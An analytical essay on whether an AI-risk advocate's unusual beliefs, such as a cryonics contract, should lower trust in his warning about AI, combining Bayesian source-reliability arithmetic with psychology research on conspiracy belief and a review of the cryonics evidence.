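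Beliefs are often linked, however. Suppose his other two beliefs are that people will one day copy minds into computers and that a copy of his brain would be him. He may have reached all three from one premise, that a person is a pattern of information and that whatever restores the pattern restores the person. If credulous and careful people who accept this premise always accept all three beliefs, the second and third are equally probable for both groups once the viewer knows about the first. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that he is credulous stays at two in three. A critic who counts the three beliefs as separate mistakes is counting at most one mistake three times.

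*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) gives a good example of this kind of double counting. A researcher calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment across several countries. The figure may be misleading, perhaps because something else causes both. Running the same command on the same data will produce the same figure whether or not it is misleading, so the second result gives him no new reason to trust the first.

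Partly linked beliefs fall in between. If half of careful cryonics customers expect people to copy minds into computers, and 80% of credulous customers do, the second belief has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. It raises the chance of credulity from 67% to 76%, whereas an independent belief would raise it to 94%. This is a problem for Cegłowski's "basket" of beliefs, because the more closely those beliefs are linked, the less each additional one reveals about the holder's judgment.

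Critics also tend to mention only the odd beliefs. If 5% of careful people and 40% of credulous people hold an odd belief, then 95% of careful people and 60% of credulous people don't, so *not* holding it is mild evidence of care. Suppose the viewer asks the scientist about five other independent matters of this kind, such as dowsing and Shakespeare, and he gives the conventional answer each time. The chance that he is credulous falls from 67% to about 17%, slightly lower than before she heard about the contract. A critic who knew all six answers and reported only the odd one would have misled her badly.

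The 5% figure may also be wrong for the comparison she needs. Most careful people have never looked into cryonics, and reject it mainly because it sounds strange. If the scientist has studied it, she should compare him with others who have studied it. Suppose 20% of careful people in that group accept it, compared with 40% of credulous people. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and the chance that he is credulous rises only from 20% to about 33%. Step 3 of the critics' inference was that people who hold odd beliefs judge badly. That is true of two in three cryonics customers under the first set of numbers, but of only one in three under the second.

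### What happens to the claim about AI

The viewer also has to work out what his warning is worth. Say that before the interview she thought there was a 5% chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. She supposes that a careful speaker would assert this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A credulous speaker would assert it half the time in either case. Write T for the chance that this particular speaker would assert the claim if it were true, and F for the chance that he would assert it if it were false. Then

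P(claim, given that he asserts it) = 0.05 × T / (0.05 × T + 0.95 × F)

Before she knows about the cryonics, T is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and F is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Hearing him raises her probability from 5% to about 19%. If she were certain he was careful, it would rise to 32%.

Once she knows about the contract, the chance that he is careful is only one in three. T falls to 0.63, F rises to 0.37, and her probability is about 8%. With three independent odd beliefs, T and F are both almost exactly 0.5, and her probability is back at 5%.

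| What she knows about him | Chance he is credulous, before he mentions AI | Her probability for the claim after he asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| No odd beliefs known | 20% | 19% |
| One odd belief | 67% | 8% |
| Three odd beliefs from one premise | 67% | 8% |
| Three independent odd beliefs | 99% | 5% |
| One belief that 20% of careful people share | 33% | 15% |
| One odd belief, five conventional ones | 17% | 21% |

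### No evidence and counter-evidence

His word had raised her estimate by about 14 percentage points, and learning about the contract lowers it by 11, from 19% to 8%. The drop can easily feel like learning something about AI, but she is only discounting what he told her. However many odd beliefs she discovers, they can't lower her estimate by more than the 14 points his word added.

This is because she imagines that a credulous speaker says the same thing equally often whether it is true or false. T therefore equals F, the two cancel out of the formula, and only her original 5% remains. She is in the same position as Goldman's listener once he has noticed the blindfold.

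His word would count against the claim only if T were smaller than F. Suppose he would assert AI risk 30% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing him assert it would then lower her probability from 5% to about 2.6%. But bad judgment alone would not make T smaller than F. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) observe in *Formal models of source reliability* that a systematically wrong source still has a lawful relationship with the truth, unlike a source that answers at random. If a man were wrong nine days out of ten about whether it would rain tomorrow, you could be right nine days out of ten by reversing his forecasts.

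A contrarian, someone who rejects the standard view on a question, can come close to this. If experts are usually right and he always disagrees with them, he will usually be wrong. But a listener who knows what the experts think has already taken that into account in her own 5%. If he would have disagreed whatever the facts were, she learns nothing more from his disagreement. AI researchers are also too divided about AI risk for there to be a standard view he could reject.

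The 5% should be her probability without this speaker's word. If part of it came from his earlier interviews, she should take that part out as well when she stops trusting him. She may then end up at 3%, say, but only because she has removed the support he gave earlier.

Treating a useless witness as reliably wrong is probably a worse error than misjudging how reliable a witness is. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that people can misjudge the quality of their evidence quite noticeably and still eventually reach the truth, provided the pieces of evidence are independent and people are right about which way each one points. Someone who takes every warning from an odd person as reassurance may have the direction wrong.

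### When the claim itself lowers trust

The viewer's trust in the scientist depends on how improbable she thought his claim about AI was, as well as on his side beliefs. At a prior probability of 5%, she would expect a careful person to assert the claim only 14% of the time and a credulous person to assert it 50% of the time. Hearing him assert it therefore raises the chance that he is credulous from 20% to 47%, before she knows anything about cryonics. Learning of his cryonics contract as well raises it to 88%.

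Two philosophers, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out the standard version of this reasoning for scientific instruments, and others have since applied it to human witnesses. A reliable source in their model is always right. An unreliable one is "no better than a randomizer" and makes a positive report with some fixed probability *a*, whatever the facts are. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* is the listener's initial trust in the source, then after a positive report

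P(source is reliable) = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

This is lower than *r* whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, whenever the claim was less likely to be true than an unreliable source was to make it. With *h* at 5%, *r* at 80% and *a* at 50%, trust drops from 80% to 29%, while the probability of the claim rises from 5% to 32%. Hahn and colleagues illustrate both changes with the example of somebody who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should think it a tiny bit more likely that the Earth is flat, and think the speaker less reliable than you did before.

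The 19% already allows for the possibility that the scientist is credulous, so lowering it because he made such an unlikely claim would count the same evidence twice. The viewer could easily make this mistake by using his claim to lower the chance that he is careful to 53%, and then using that figure to decide how much weight to give the same claim. She would arrive at 11% instead of 19%.

The rarity of a message can matter even when its meaning doesn't change. Suppose careful people rarely talk about the end of the world, and would assert AI risk only 9% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The ratio is still nine to one, so the assertion would be as informative as before if the speaker were known to be careful. But the viewer's probability now rises only to about 8% instead of 19%, because a speaker who asserts AI risk is probably credulous. Noor and Yang (2026),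 in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, treat this effect of rarity as the defining sign of incomplete trust. Only the ratio matters to someone who trusts a source completely, while a rare message also makes a less trusting person doubt where it came from, as when an acquaintance from work emails to ask for money and you suspect a scam.

A lot depends on the value of *a*. Suppose credulous people asserted this particular claim only 5% of the time, whether or not it was true. Hearing the scientist would then make the viewer trust him *more* and raise her probability for the claim to 30%. It would still be 21% after she learned about the cryonics contract. So a critic has to show both that an advocate is probably credulous and that credulous people are likely to end up believing this claim rather than one of the many other exciting things they could believe. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter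 of a book by Bovens and Hartmann, gives a related result for several witnesses, under the name "too odd not to be true". If independent witnesses all make the same implausible report, it can deserve more confidence than a plausible one, because unreliable people would rarely hit on the same strange story by chance. This holds only if the witnesses are independent, and Duncan doubts that the people who warn of AI are.

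Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report can lower confidence in a hypothesis. A scientist tests one consequence of a hypothesis, gets a positive result and becomes more confident. She tests a different consequence with the same instrument, gets another positive result, and becomes less confident than she was after the first, though still more confident than before either test. This can happen if she had little trust in the instrument, the tests were weak, and a broken instrument would usually give positive results anyway. People react in much the same way to someone who accepts every futuristic idea they hear about.

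### Do people reason this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested something close to the critics' inference. Some participants imagined hearing Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, tell someone that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Others imagined him advising the person to drink plenty. Later he told all of them that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated how convincing this was from 0 to 10. Without being asked to think about reliability, participants rated the second claim an average of 0.64 points lower across five such pairs of claims when the first had been odd, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations.

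So people do trust a speaker less after an unrelated remark, at least a little. But the topics in the experiment were not far apart. Michael's two claims were both about medicine, and a sports reporter's were about horse racing and yachts, whereas cryonics and machine learning have less in common.

In two other experiments, Collins and colleagues found that people sometimes go below their starting point. Participants rated a claim on its own, then again after learning who had made it. When the speaker seemed unreliable (Michael was now a drug addict), the average rating fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other. The researchers took this as evidence that people treat some speakers as reliably wrong. A simpler explanation may be that participants rated the claim higher at first because a printed claim already looks like something somebody believes. They would then have removed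 that increase when they learned the speaker was Michael, as the viewer did when she went from 19% to 8%.

### What the models assume

Anyone who uses the viewer's arithmetic assumes that being careful or credulous is a single trait, which shapes a person's views on both cryonics and AI. Psychologists have to measure how strongly errors on one subject correlate with errors on another. If the scientist can be careful about computers and credulous about death, the likelihood ratio of 8 applies to the scientist's judgment about death rather than about AI.

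The models also treat a source's reliability as independent of whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues think this is usually safe, since whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect the honesty of an acquaintance who posts about it. They mention an exception for claims about human psychology. If everyone suffers from confirmation bias, the person who tells you so probably does too.

Claveau objects to the randomizer because, he argues, unreliable sources in real science are far more likely to lean consistently in one direction than to give random answers. One can sometimes correct for the lean. When the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, early critics suspected that the clocks were out of sync. If you know how far off a clock is, you can work out the right time. Similarly, a listener who knows that an advocate tends to double every risk can halve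 his estimates and still learn from them. The viewer's credulous type doesn't allow for this kind of correction, so her numbers may overstate how much she should discard.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for sources that are worse than random. As Merdes and colleagues describe it, the listener spreads her trust over every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and revises it after each report. If the average falls below one half, she treats what the source says as evidence of the opposite. Suppose her average starts at two thirds, as in their simulations, and she hears someone make two unrelated claims, each of which she considers 5% likely. By Olsson's formulas, her average trust falls to 0.52 after the first claim and 0.42 after the second. If the speaker then gives a warning about AI that she also considers 5% likely, hearing it lowers her probability that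 it is true to 3.7%.

This result, which the simpler model ruled out, should make us suspicious of Olsson's model. The listener concludes that the speaker is less reliable than a coin toss because he has disagreed with her twice, though she hasn't caught him in any known error. Merdes and colleagues call it problematic that a listener's prior opinions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. The listener's inference also closely resembles the bootstrapping in Elga's horse-race example.

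The simulations by Merdes and colleagues give another reason for caution. Artificial listeners each heard ten reports from one source. Some revised their trust in the source according to how plausible its reports seemed, while others assumed throughout that it was right about two thirds of the time. The two groups ended up almost equally accurate when they started with no opinion about the claim. When they started with a strong and well-founded opinion, the listeners who revised their trust nearly ignored the reports, and with very reliable sources some of them did worse than those who never revised it.

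Revising trust can also drive people apart. After the same warning, a viewer who already thought AI risk 80% likely lowers the chance that the scientist is credulous from 20% to 14%, while the viewer who thought the risk 5% likely raises that chance to 47%. Hahn and colleagues simulated whole populations and found that some split into opposing camps, each certain it was right, even when the members never talked to one another and learned only from the world. This never happened among listeners who kept their trust fixed and didn't talk.

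Hahn and colleagues contrast this way of judging a source with how a manufacturer judges a new pregnancy test, by trying it on many women and waiting to see who has a baby. Cryonics has no such results yet, so the likelihood ratio of 8 is no more reliable than the viewer's grounds for thinking that careful people reject cryonics.

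## Do people who err on one subject err on others?

The viewer assumed that cryonics contracts are eight times as common among credulous people as among careful ones, which implies that credulity and having a contract are correlated. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together. At 0, knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, and at 1 they match perfectly. A negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Among her thousand speakers, the correlation is about 0.43. Psychologists have been measuring similar correlations for more than thirty years, mostly using belief in conspiracy theories, ghosts and quack remedies.

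### From one conspiracy theory to the next

In April 1992, student interviewers telephoned 348 people in southwestern New Jersey and asked about ten conspiracy theories then in the news (Goertzel 1994, *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*). People who believed one theory tended to believe others, even when the subjects had little in common. For example, those who thought a conspiracy had killed President Kennedy were more likely to think that the Air Force was hiding evidence of flying saucers (r = 0.24). The 45 correlations among the ten theories average about 0.28 but vary widely. Beliefs in two theories about the government spreading AIDS correlated at 0.78, while belief in the flying saucer theory and belief in a Japanese plot against the American economy correlated at only 0.03.

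Goertzel suggested that many conspiracy theorists have a "monological" belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for the others. He pointed out that Black Americans were more likely to know about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades, and so were more likely to suspect a plot behind AIDS. That suspicion was wrong, but it came from knowledge of a real scandal rather than a willingness to believe anything.

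Why odd beliefs cluster matters for step 3 of the critics' inference, that people who hold such beliefs judge badly. If beliefs cluster because each one supports the next, a person's errors should stay within related subjects. The critics need a cause that would also affect how the person thinks about machine learning. *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems* reports that changing people's minds about one pseudoscientific claim could also shift related beliefs. The paper leaves open whether a general susceptibility produces the particular beliefs or is just the sum of those beliefs.

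In *Dead and alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) reported a result that seemed much more damning. Among 137 participants, the more someone believed that Princess Diana had faked her death, the more they believed that she had been murdered. A second group of 102 people showed the same pattern for the theories that Osama bin Laden was still alive and that he had died before American forces raided his house. Other researchers often cited these results as proof that conspiracy theorists will believe flat contradictions, which would make them poor guides to most subjects.

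The answers could also correlate without anyone believing both theories. People who think Diana died in a car accident will strongly disagree with both, and enough of them in a sample will produce a correlation. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, who were also asked whether they accepted the official account of each event. Contradictory theories correlated at 0.40 across everyone and at 0.43 among people who accepted the official account. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and for theories about whether somebody was dead or alive it was −0.25.

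People who rejected an official account agreed more with every alternative than people who accepted it did, so hearing that a speaker believes a conspiracy theory tells a listener something about the speaker's other beliefs. But the people who rejected the official account didn't agree with all the alternatives. In the first British sample, those who doubted the official story about Diana rated the claim that she faked her death at 1.31 on average, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Those who accepted the official story rated it at 1.12. Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that correlations between compatible theories, such as those Goertzel found, may also come partly from people who reject every theory.

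Not everyone accepts this. In *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, Miller (2020) found that 15% of respondents thought it was at least probably true both that China had released the coronavirus as a weapon and that the United States had released it by accident. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) reanalysed eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including van Prooijen's. They converted participants' ratings into probabilities and counted people as incoherent if the probabilities they gave to two incompatible theories added up to more than 1. By this measure, 58% of people who scored high on belief in conspiracies were incoherent at least once, compared with 11% of those who scored low.

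That very large gap may partly reflect the measure, which is more likely to count believers as incoherent. If someone rates one theory 3 out of 5 and its rival 4 out of 5, the ratings convert to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to more than 1, so that person counts as incoherent. The measure can't count someone who rates every theory 1 out of 5 as incoherent, however badly they reason.

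Miani and colleagues saw this difficulty and ran a better test. They gave 469 Americans short stories about invented events and asked for explicit probabilities. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears while skiing and comes home three days later. Some participants had to say how likely it was that she had fallen from a cliff, and how likely that an avalanche had caught her, when only one could be the explanation. Participants more inclined to believe in conspiracies were more likely to give incoherent answers even when neither explanation involved a conspiracy, although their incoherent answers were no further from coherence than other people's. The link was stronger for explanations that did involve a conspiracy. This is some of the best evidence for step 3, because people inclined towards one kind of odd belief were more likely to make a reasoning mistake on an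 unrelated subject.

### Ghosts, quack remedies and true conspiracies

Lobato, Mendoza and colleagues (2014) looked beyond conspiracy theories in *Examining the Relationship Between Conspiracy Theories, Paranormal Beliefs, and Pseudoscience Acceptance*, a survey of people at a university. Belief in the paranormal correlated with belief in conspiracy theories at 0.52 and with belief in pseudoscience at 0.36. Belief in conspiracy theories correlated with belief in pseudoscience at 0.49. These are fairly large correlations for psychology, but some of the connection may come from overlapping questions. It isn't obvious, for example, whether believing that the full moon makes people behave strangely is paranormal or pseudoscientific.

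In *The Generality of Belief in Unsubstantiated Claims*, Bensley and colleagues (2019) gave 286 psychology students, most of them in their first year, separate questionnaires on different kinds of belief. All six measures correlated positively, but much more strongly when their topics were similar. Students who believed false conspiracy theories also tended to believe ones made up for the study (a correlation of 0.86). Belief in the made-up theories barely predicted whether a student thought that astrology and phrenology were scientific (0.17). The researchers also found two clusters of belief, one of conspiracy theories and the other of mistakes about science, psychology and the paranormal, which were distinct but correlated at 0.61.

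The researchers also included ten conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's LSD experiments on people. Students who believed the false theories were more likely to believe these too (0.45). They were readier than others to suspect powerful people of conspiring, rather than simply prone to being wrong, and this led them to correct answers on some items and incorrect answers on others. Yudkowsky has proposed a similar tendency behind unorthodox opinions in general, which he calls a contrarian factor.

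Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, looked at an experiment in which people who believed existing conspiracy theories were also more likely to believe an invented one. He saw nothing unusual or problematic in their reasoning. Someone who already thinks that companies often hide the truth will naturally find another such story easier to accept. If the starting belief is false, the new one will often be false too, but the person hasn't necessarily reasoned badly in moving from one to the other.

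### Careful thinking

If bad reasoning produces false beliefs on many subjects, people who reason better should hold fewer of them. Psychologists often measure how well people reason with the cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues developed another measure, in which people rate how profound they find sentences that sound deep but mean nothing.

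People who do well on such measures tend to believe only slightly fewer conspiracy theories. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 145 samples, puts the correlation at −0.19. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in reflective thinking account for around 4% of the differences in conspiracy belief.

People who think more analytically tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories, but it is less clear that one causes the other. A well-known 2014 paper found that prompting people to think analytically reduced their belief in conspiracy theories, but researchers who repeated two of its experiments in 2024 found no such effect. Longer training may work better. *Reflection Predicts and Leads To Decreased Conspiracy Belief* (2025) found that teaching people to avoid common biases reduced their belief in conspiracies. It also found the correlation in several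 cultures, and more strongly outside rich Western countries. Yet according to PsyPost's *Culture moderates beliefs that are inconsistent with established scientific evidence*, analytic thinking went with fewer unfounded beliefs among Western participants but made no difference among Japanese ones. The Japanese result counts against treating careful thinking as a universal protection against odd beliefs.

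Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, object that most researchers ask people about conspiracy theories that are false or wildly implausible. A link between poor reasoning and belief in these theories may only show that people who reason badly believe implausible things. They describe two German studies, led by Marius Frenken, that separated a theory's plausibility from whether it alleged a conspiracy. In the first, participants judged invented theories, some of which an earlier group had found plausible and some implausible. Participants who did worse on reasoning measures believed more of the implausible theories, but not more of the plausible ones. The second study used the same kind of theory throughout and varied the evidence. Weaker reasoning was linked to belief in the theories that the evidence made implausible, but not to belief in those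 it supported.

So an unusual belief suggests poor reasoning only to the extent that the evidence is against it. A critic who wants to use these studies must first show that the evidence is against the advocate's belief.

*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing whether people can tell good theories from bad. In the first study, 247 people rated 16 documented conspiracies and 16 that lack good evidence. People who believed more of one kind also believed more of the other (a correlation of 0.69). Those who scored better on a test of scientific reasoning believed fewer of the unsupported theories (−0.29), but scores were almost unrelated to belief in the documented ones (−0.05). Scores were most closely related to how well a person separated the two kinds (0.31). Across the later studies, people who rejected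 nearly everything and people who accepted nearly everything both did worse on the reasoning measures than people who could tell the difference.

This is another reason for the viewer to ask the scientist about dowsing and Shakespeare as well as cryonics. If the scientist accepts every strange idea she mentions, he resembles Robson's indiscriminate believers. A critic who has never accepted an unusual idea may have the opposite problem and just dislike unusual ideas.

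### Experts and forecasters

Competence is often narrower than people expect. A chess master can glance at a position from a real game and rebuild most of it from memory, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. The master has learned thousands of patterns that occur in chess, and these don't help elsewhere. Likewise, a brilliant programmer may know nothing useful about preserving brains, and vice versa.

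The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts forecast about as well outside their specialities as within them. Their way of thinking mattered more, and those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Cegłowski complains that believers in superintelligence follow a long chain of abstract reasoning and feel sure of the result, which is roughly to say that they belong to the second group.

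Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. After each year, the organisers picked out the best 2% of forecasters, who as a group stayed well ahead on new questions the following year. The questions covered elections, wars, oil prices and epidemics, and nobody could have been an expert in all of them. Good judgment can therefore carry across subjects, and presumably bad judgment can too. But events settled most of these questions within about a year, and people who forecast such questions well may have no special ability to predict what machines will do in twenty years. The result also doesn't show that somebody's beliefs are a good substitute for their forecasts, because Tetlock identified the best forecasters by scoring their predictions, not by looking at their beliefs about subjects such as life after death.

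### Judging shapes by politics

Even if side beliefs are some evidence of a person's judgment, others may not use that evidence well. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn who is good at a task while also learning who shares their politics.

Americans recruited online tried to work out which coloured shapes were "blaps", though there was no rule to discover. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw an answer supposedly given by another participant but actually given by one of four computer programs. For the shapes, they also learned who had been right. Two programs agreed with the person on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one program was right on 80% of the shapes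 and the other on 50%, no better than chance.

Participants then rated how good each source was at identifying blaps. In a final stage, they saw 120 new shapes and chose which of two sources to consult on each. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a financial incentive to pick the accurate sources. Of the 154 people who finished the first stage, only the 97 who could reliably tell which sources resembled them went on to the last stage. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

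| Source | Rated skill at shapes (0 to 100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's politics, 80% right | 75 | 33% |
| Shares the participant's politics, 50% right | 69 | 30% |
| Opposes the participant's politics, 80% right | 63 | 24% |
| Opposes the participant's politics, 50% right | 56 | 13% |

People noticed accuracy, but they gave at least as much weight to politics. They thought a political ally who was guessing was better at the shape task than an opponent who was right four times out of five, and they consulted the ally more often. When Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with 101 people, participants again rated the guessing ally as more skilled than the accurate opponent. They also consulted the ally slightly more often (27% against 23%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

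Each participant saw a source judge only 20 shapes, which is limited evidence of skill, but they had no reason to make up for it by considering the source's politics. In ordinary life, a person's opinions may be weakly related to their abilities, but the researchers had set the true connection between politics and skill at judging shapes to zero. The experiment shows that people will find a connection when none exists, even when they have better evidence and money at stake.

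A viewer who dislikes cryonics may be making the same mistake, although cryonics wasn't among the political statements. She would probably feel that the scientist isn't much good at computers whether or not that was true, so her feeling is weak evidence. In a community where many people admire cryonics, listeners may make the opposite mistake and give an advocate's views on AI more credit than his work deserves, because he agrees with them about other things.

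### Do the findings apply to cryonics customers?

None of these researchers asked people about cryonics or the simulation hypothesis, so none compared believers in either idea with other people on questions that have known answers. A critic who relies on this research is extrapolating to different beliefs and different people.

Even if the extrapolation were sound, it would justify a smaller discount than the viewer applied. Suppose that signing up for cryonics has a correlation of only 0.19 with credulity, the same as conspiracy belief has with unreflective thinking, and that the viewer's other assumptions hold: 20% of speakers are credulous and 12% have cryonics contracts. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to about 2.7, and learning of the contract would raise the chance that the scientist is credulous from 20% to 40%, instead of 67%. After his warning, her probability that AI will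 kill or disempower humanity would be about 13%, compared with 8% under her original figures and 19% if she had known nothing about the contract.

This conversion is rough. Reflection tests measure good judgment imperfectly, so the true connection could be stronger than 0.19. It could also be weaker for a single belief, because researchers usually add up answers about many conspiracy theories, and one belief is weaker evidence about a person than a whole list.

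The people studied were also different. Goertzel's respondents were a cross-section of three counties, and Bensley's were mostly first-year students. AI researchers and rationalists are unusually well educated, and many enjoy the kind of puzzle used in reflection tests. When everyone in a group scores high, differences in their scores can't explain much. If reasoning scores varied half as much in this group as in the general population, and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.19 would shrink to about 0.10.

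Goertzel found no significant correlation between education and overall belief in conspiracies. In *Epistemic Rationality* (2018), Ståhl and van Prooijen found that analytic thinking protected people against unfounded beliefs only if they also cared about basing their opinions on evidence. Rationalists say they care a great deal about this, and if they do, then by this account they should hold fewer unfounded beliefs than other clever people. A critic can answer that they care less than they think, and a rationalist can answer that cryonics isn't unfounded. These studies can't settle either point.

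How somebody came to hold the belief also matters. Most people who believe the moon landing was faked have had to reject what nearly everyone around them thinks. A programmer who moves to Berkeley and makes friends on LessWrong may hear people he respects discuss cryonics every month, and may sign up for much the same reason that others take out life insurance. This may show that he is too easily influenced by his friends, but it doesn't show that he makes mistakes on every subject. If he got his views on AI from the same friends, their influence would be a reason to be careful about those views too.

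Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could ask several hundred people who work on machine learning what they think of cryonics and whether we live in a simulation, then have them forecast a few dozen developments in AI whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. If those who hold the unusual beliefs forecast no worse than their colleagues, a critic would have little reason to treat a cryonics contract as a sign of poor judgment about AI.

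## Are cryonics and the simulation hypothesis signs of bad judgment?

Until somebody tests how well cryonics customers forecast AI, a critic who holds cryonics against an AI-risk advocate has to show that believing in cryonics is itself mistaken or badly reasoned. The same goes for the simulation hypothesis.

### What cryonics preserves

Cryonics depends on the idea that the brain stores long-term memories and personality in its physical structure, much as a hard drive keeps its files when the power is off. There is good evidence that the brain can keep them without constant activity. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and according to *Structural brain preservation* this has no major effect on the patient's long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche victims have also kept their memories and personality after long periods without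 blood flow to the brain.

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* describes the ideal procedure. As soon as the patient's heart stops, a team restarts the circulation, cools the body to just above freezing, adds a medical antifreeze, and then stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Enough antifreeze makes the water in the brain harden into a glass (vitrification) instead of forming ice, which would tear the tissue. Some researchers prefer to treat the brain first with aldehydes, chemicals that lock its proteins in place. This preserves fine structure well but would certainly kill a living person.

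Nobody has ever revived a cryonics patient. Supporters mostly imagine two ways of doing it, both described in *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026). Future doctors might repair the brain with molecular machines, or scan it and run a working copy on a computer (whole-brain emulation). Cryonics patients are medically and legally dead, but supporters hope they have not undergone "information-theoretic" death, the irreversible loss of the brain structure that made them who they were.

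For cryonics to work, the procedure must preserve the relevant structure, the storage company or a successor must last until revival is possible, and somebody must then want to revive the customer. If the method is emulation, the copy must also be the same person as the customer, and philosophers dispute whether it would be.

### How good is the evidence?

The best recent evidence for vitrification comes from mice. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) kept thin slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in a glassy state for up to a week. After they rewarmed the slices, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Repeated stimulation still strengthened the connections between neurons, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning.

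The team then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and they could watch it only briefly, because brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway. They didn't revive a mouse or test whether a memory had survived. Researchers have tested memory in worms, which still showed learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. But as *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* points out, nobody has independently replicated the result, and the worm has about 300 neurons, while a human has roughly 86 billion.

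One of the main scientific objections to cryonics is that vitrification shrinks the brain. Water leaves the tissue faster than the antifreeze can enter it, and *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reports that the brain can lose half its weight or more. The tissue is then so compressed that researchers can't tell under an electron microscope whether the connections between neurons are intact. Scientists also filled rabbit brains with antifreeze and then partly rehydrated them, without vitrifying them in between. They could recognise neurons and synapses, but still couldn't clearly trace the connections. When they removed more of the antifreeze, some of the neurons burst. The scientists say they have since solved this problem but haven't published the data.

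Another objection is that people rarely die under laboratory conditions. The brain starts to deteriorate once its blood supply fails, and clots can keep the antifreeze from reaching all of it. German, Grotemeyer and colleagues describe a woman with a fatal nerve disease who arranged an assisted death and asked their hospital to preserve her brain. Legal formalities and transport delayed the autopsy until 20 hours after she died. Synapses were still visible in the sample they examined, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes. In two similar cases, the team received each brain after more than 24 hours and found marked decay.

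Vitrifying a human brain within a few hours of death seems to work better, though the evidence comes from one man. He died of cancer at 73, after his brain had been short of oxygen for two days. The team began adding antifreeze three hours after his death and stored small samples for four years. When they partly rehydrated some of the samples, the cells regained their general shapes. But they examined these only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the fine connections survived.

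Nectome, a Portland company, wants to avoid most of the delay by having its surgeons start about ten minutes after the heart stops. The company says it has preserved a whole pig brain down to individual synapses, and it plans to offer the procedure to terminally ill people, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026).

So the objections are strong against the cryonics many customers will actually get, but weaker against the best version anyone could now perform. Becker's neurobiologist was talking about what companies currently sell when he called cryonics "garbage", and he could be right even if a perfectly preserved brain would retain a person's memories.

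### What neuroscientists and doctors think

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists to imagine that someone had successfully preserved a laboratory animal's brain with aldehydes and cold under ideal conditions. Of these neuroscientists, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

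They then gave the probability that such a brain would retain "sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%. They also estimated the chance that someone could in theory use the brain to build an emulation that behaved as if it had the original animal's memories. The median was 40% if scientists had recorded brain activity only in other animals of the species, and 62% if they had recorded the same animal's brain cells while it was alive.

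Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, a sharp disagreement that the median obscures. The memory specialists had a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

These numbers may be unreliable because only about 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of respondents didn't finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people who liked cryonics probably weren't more likely to take part. But the researchers have an interest in the answer. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation ("biostasis" is another word for cryonics), and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book about how and why we should abolish death.

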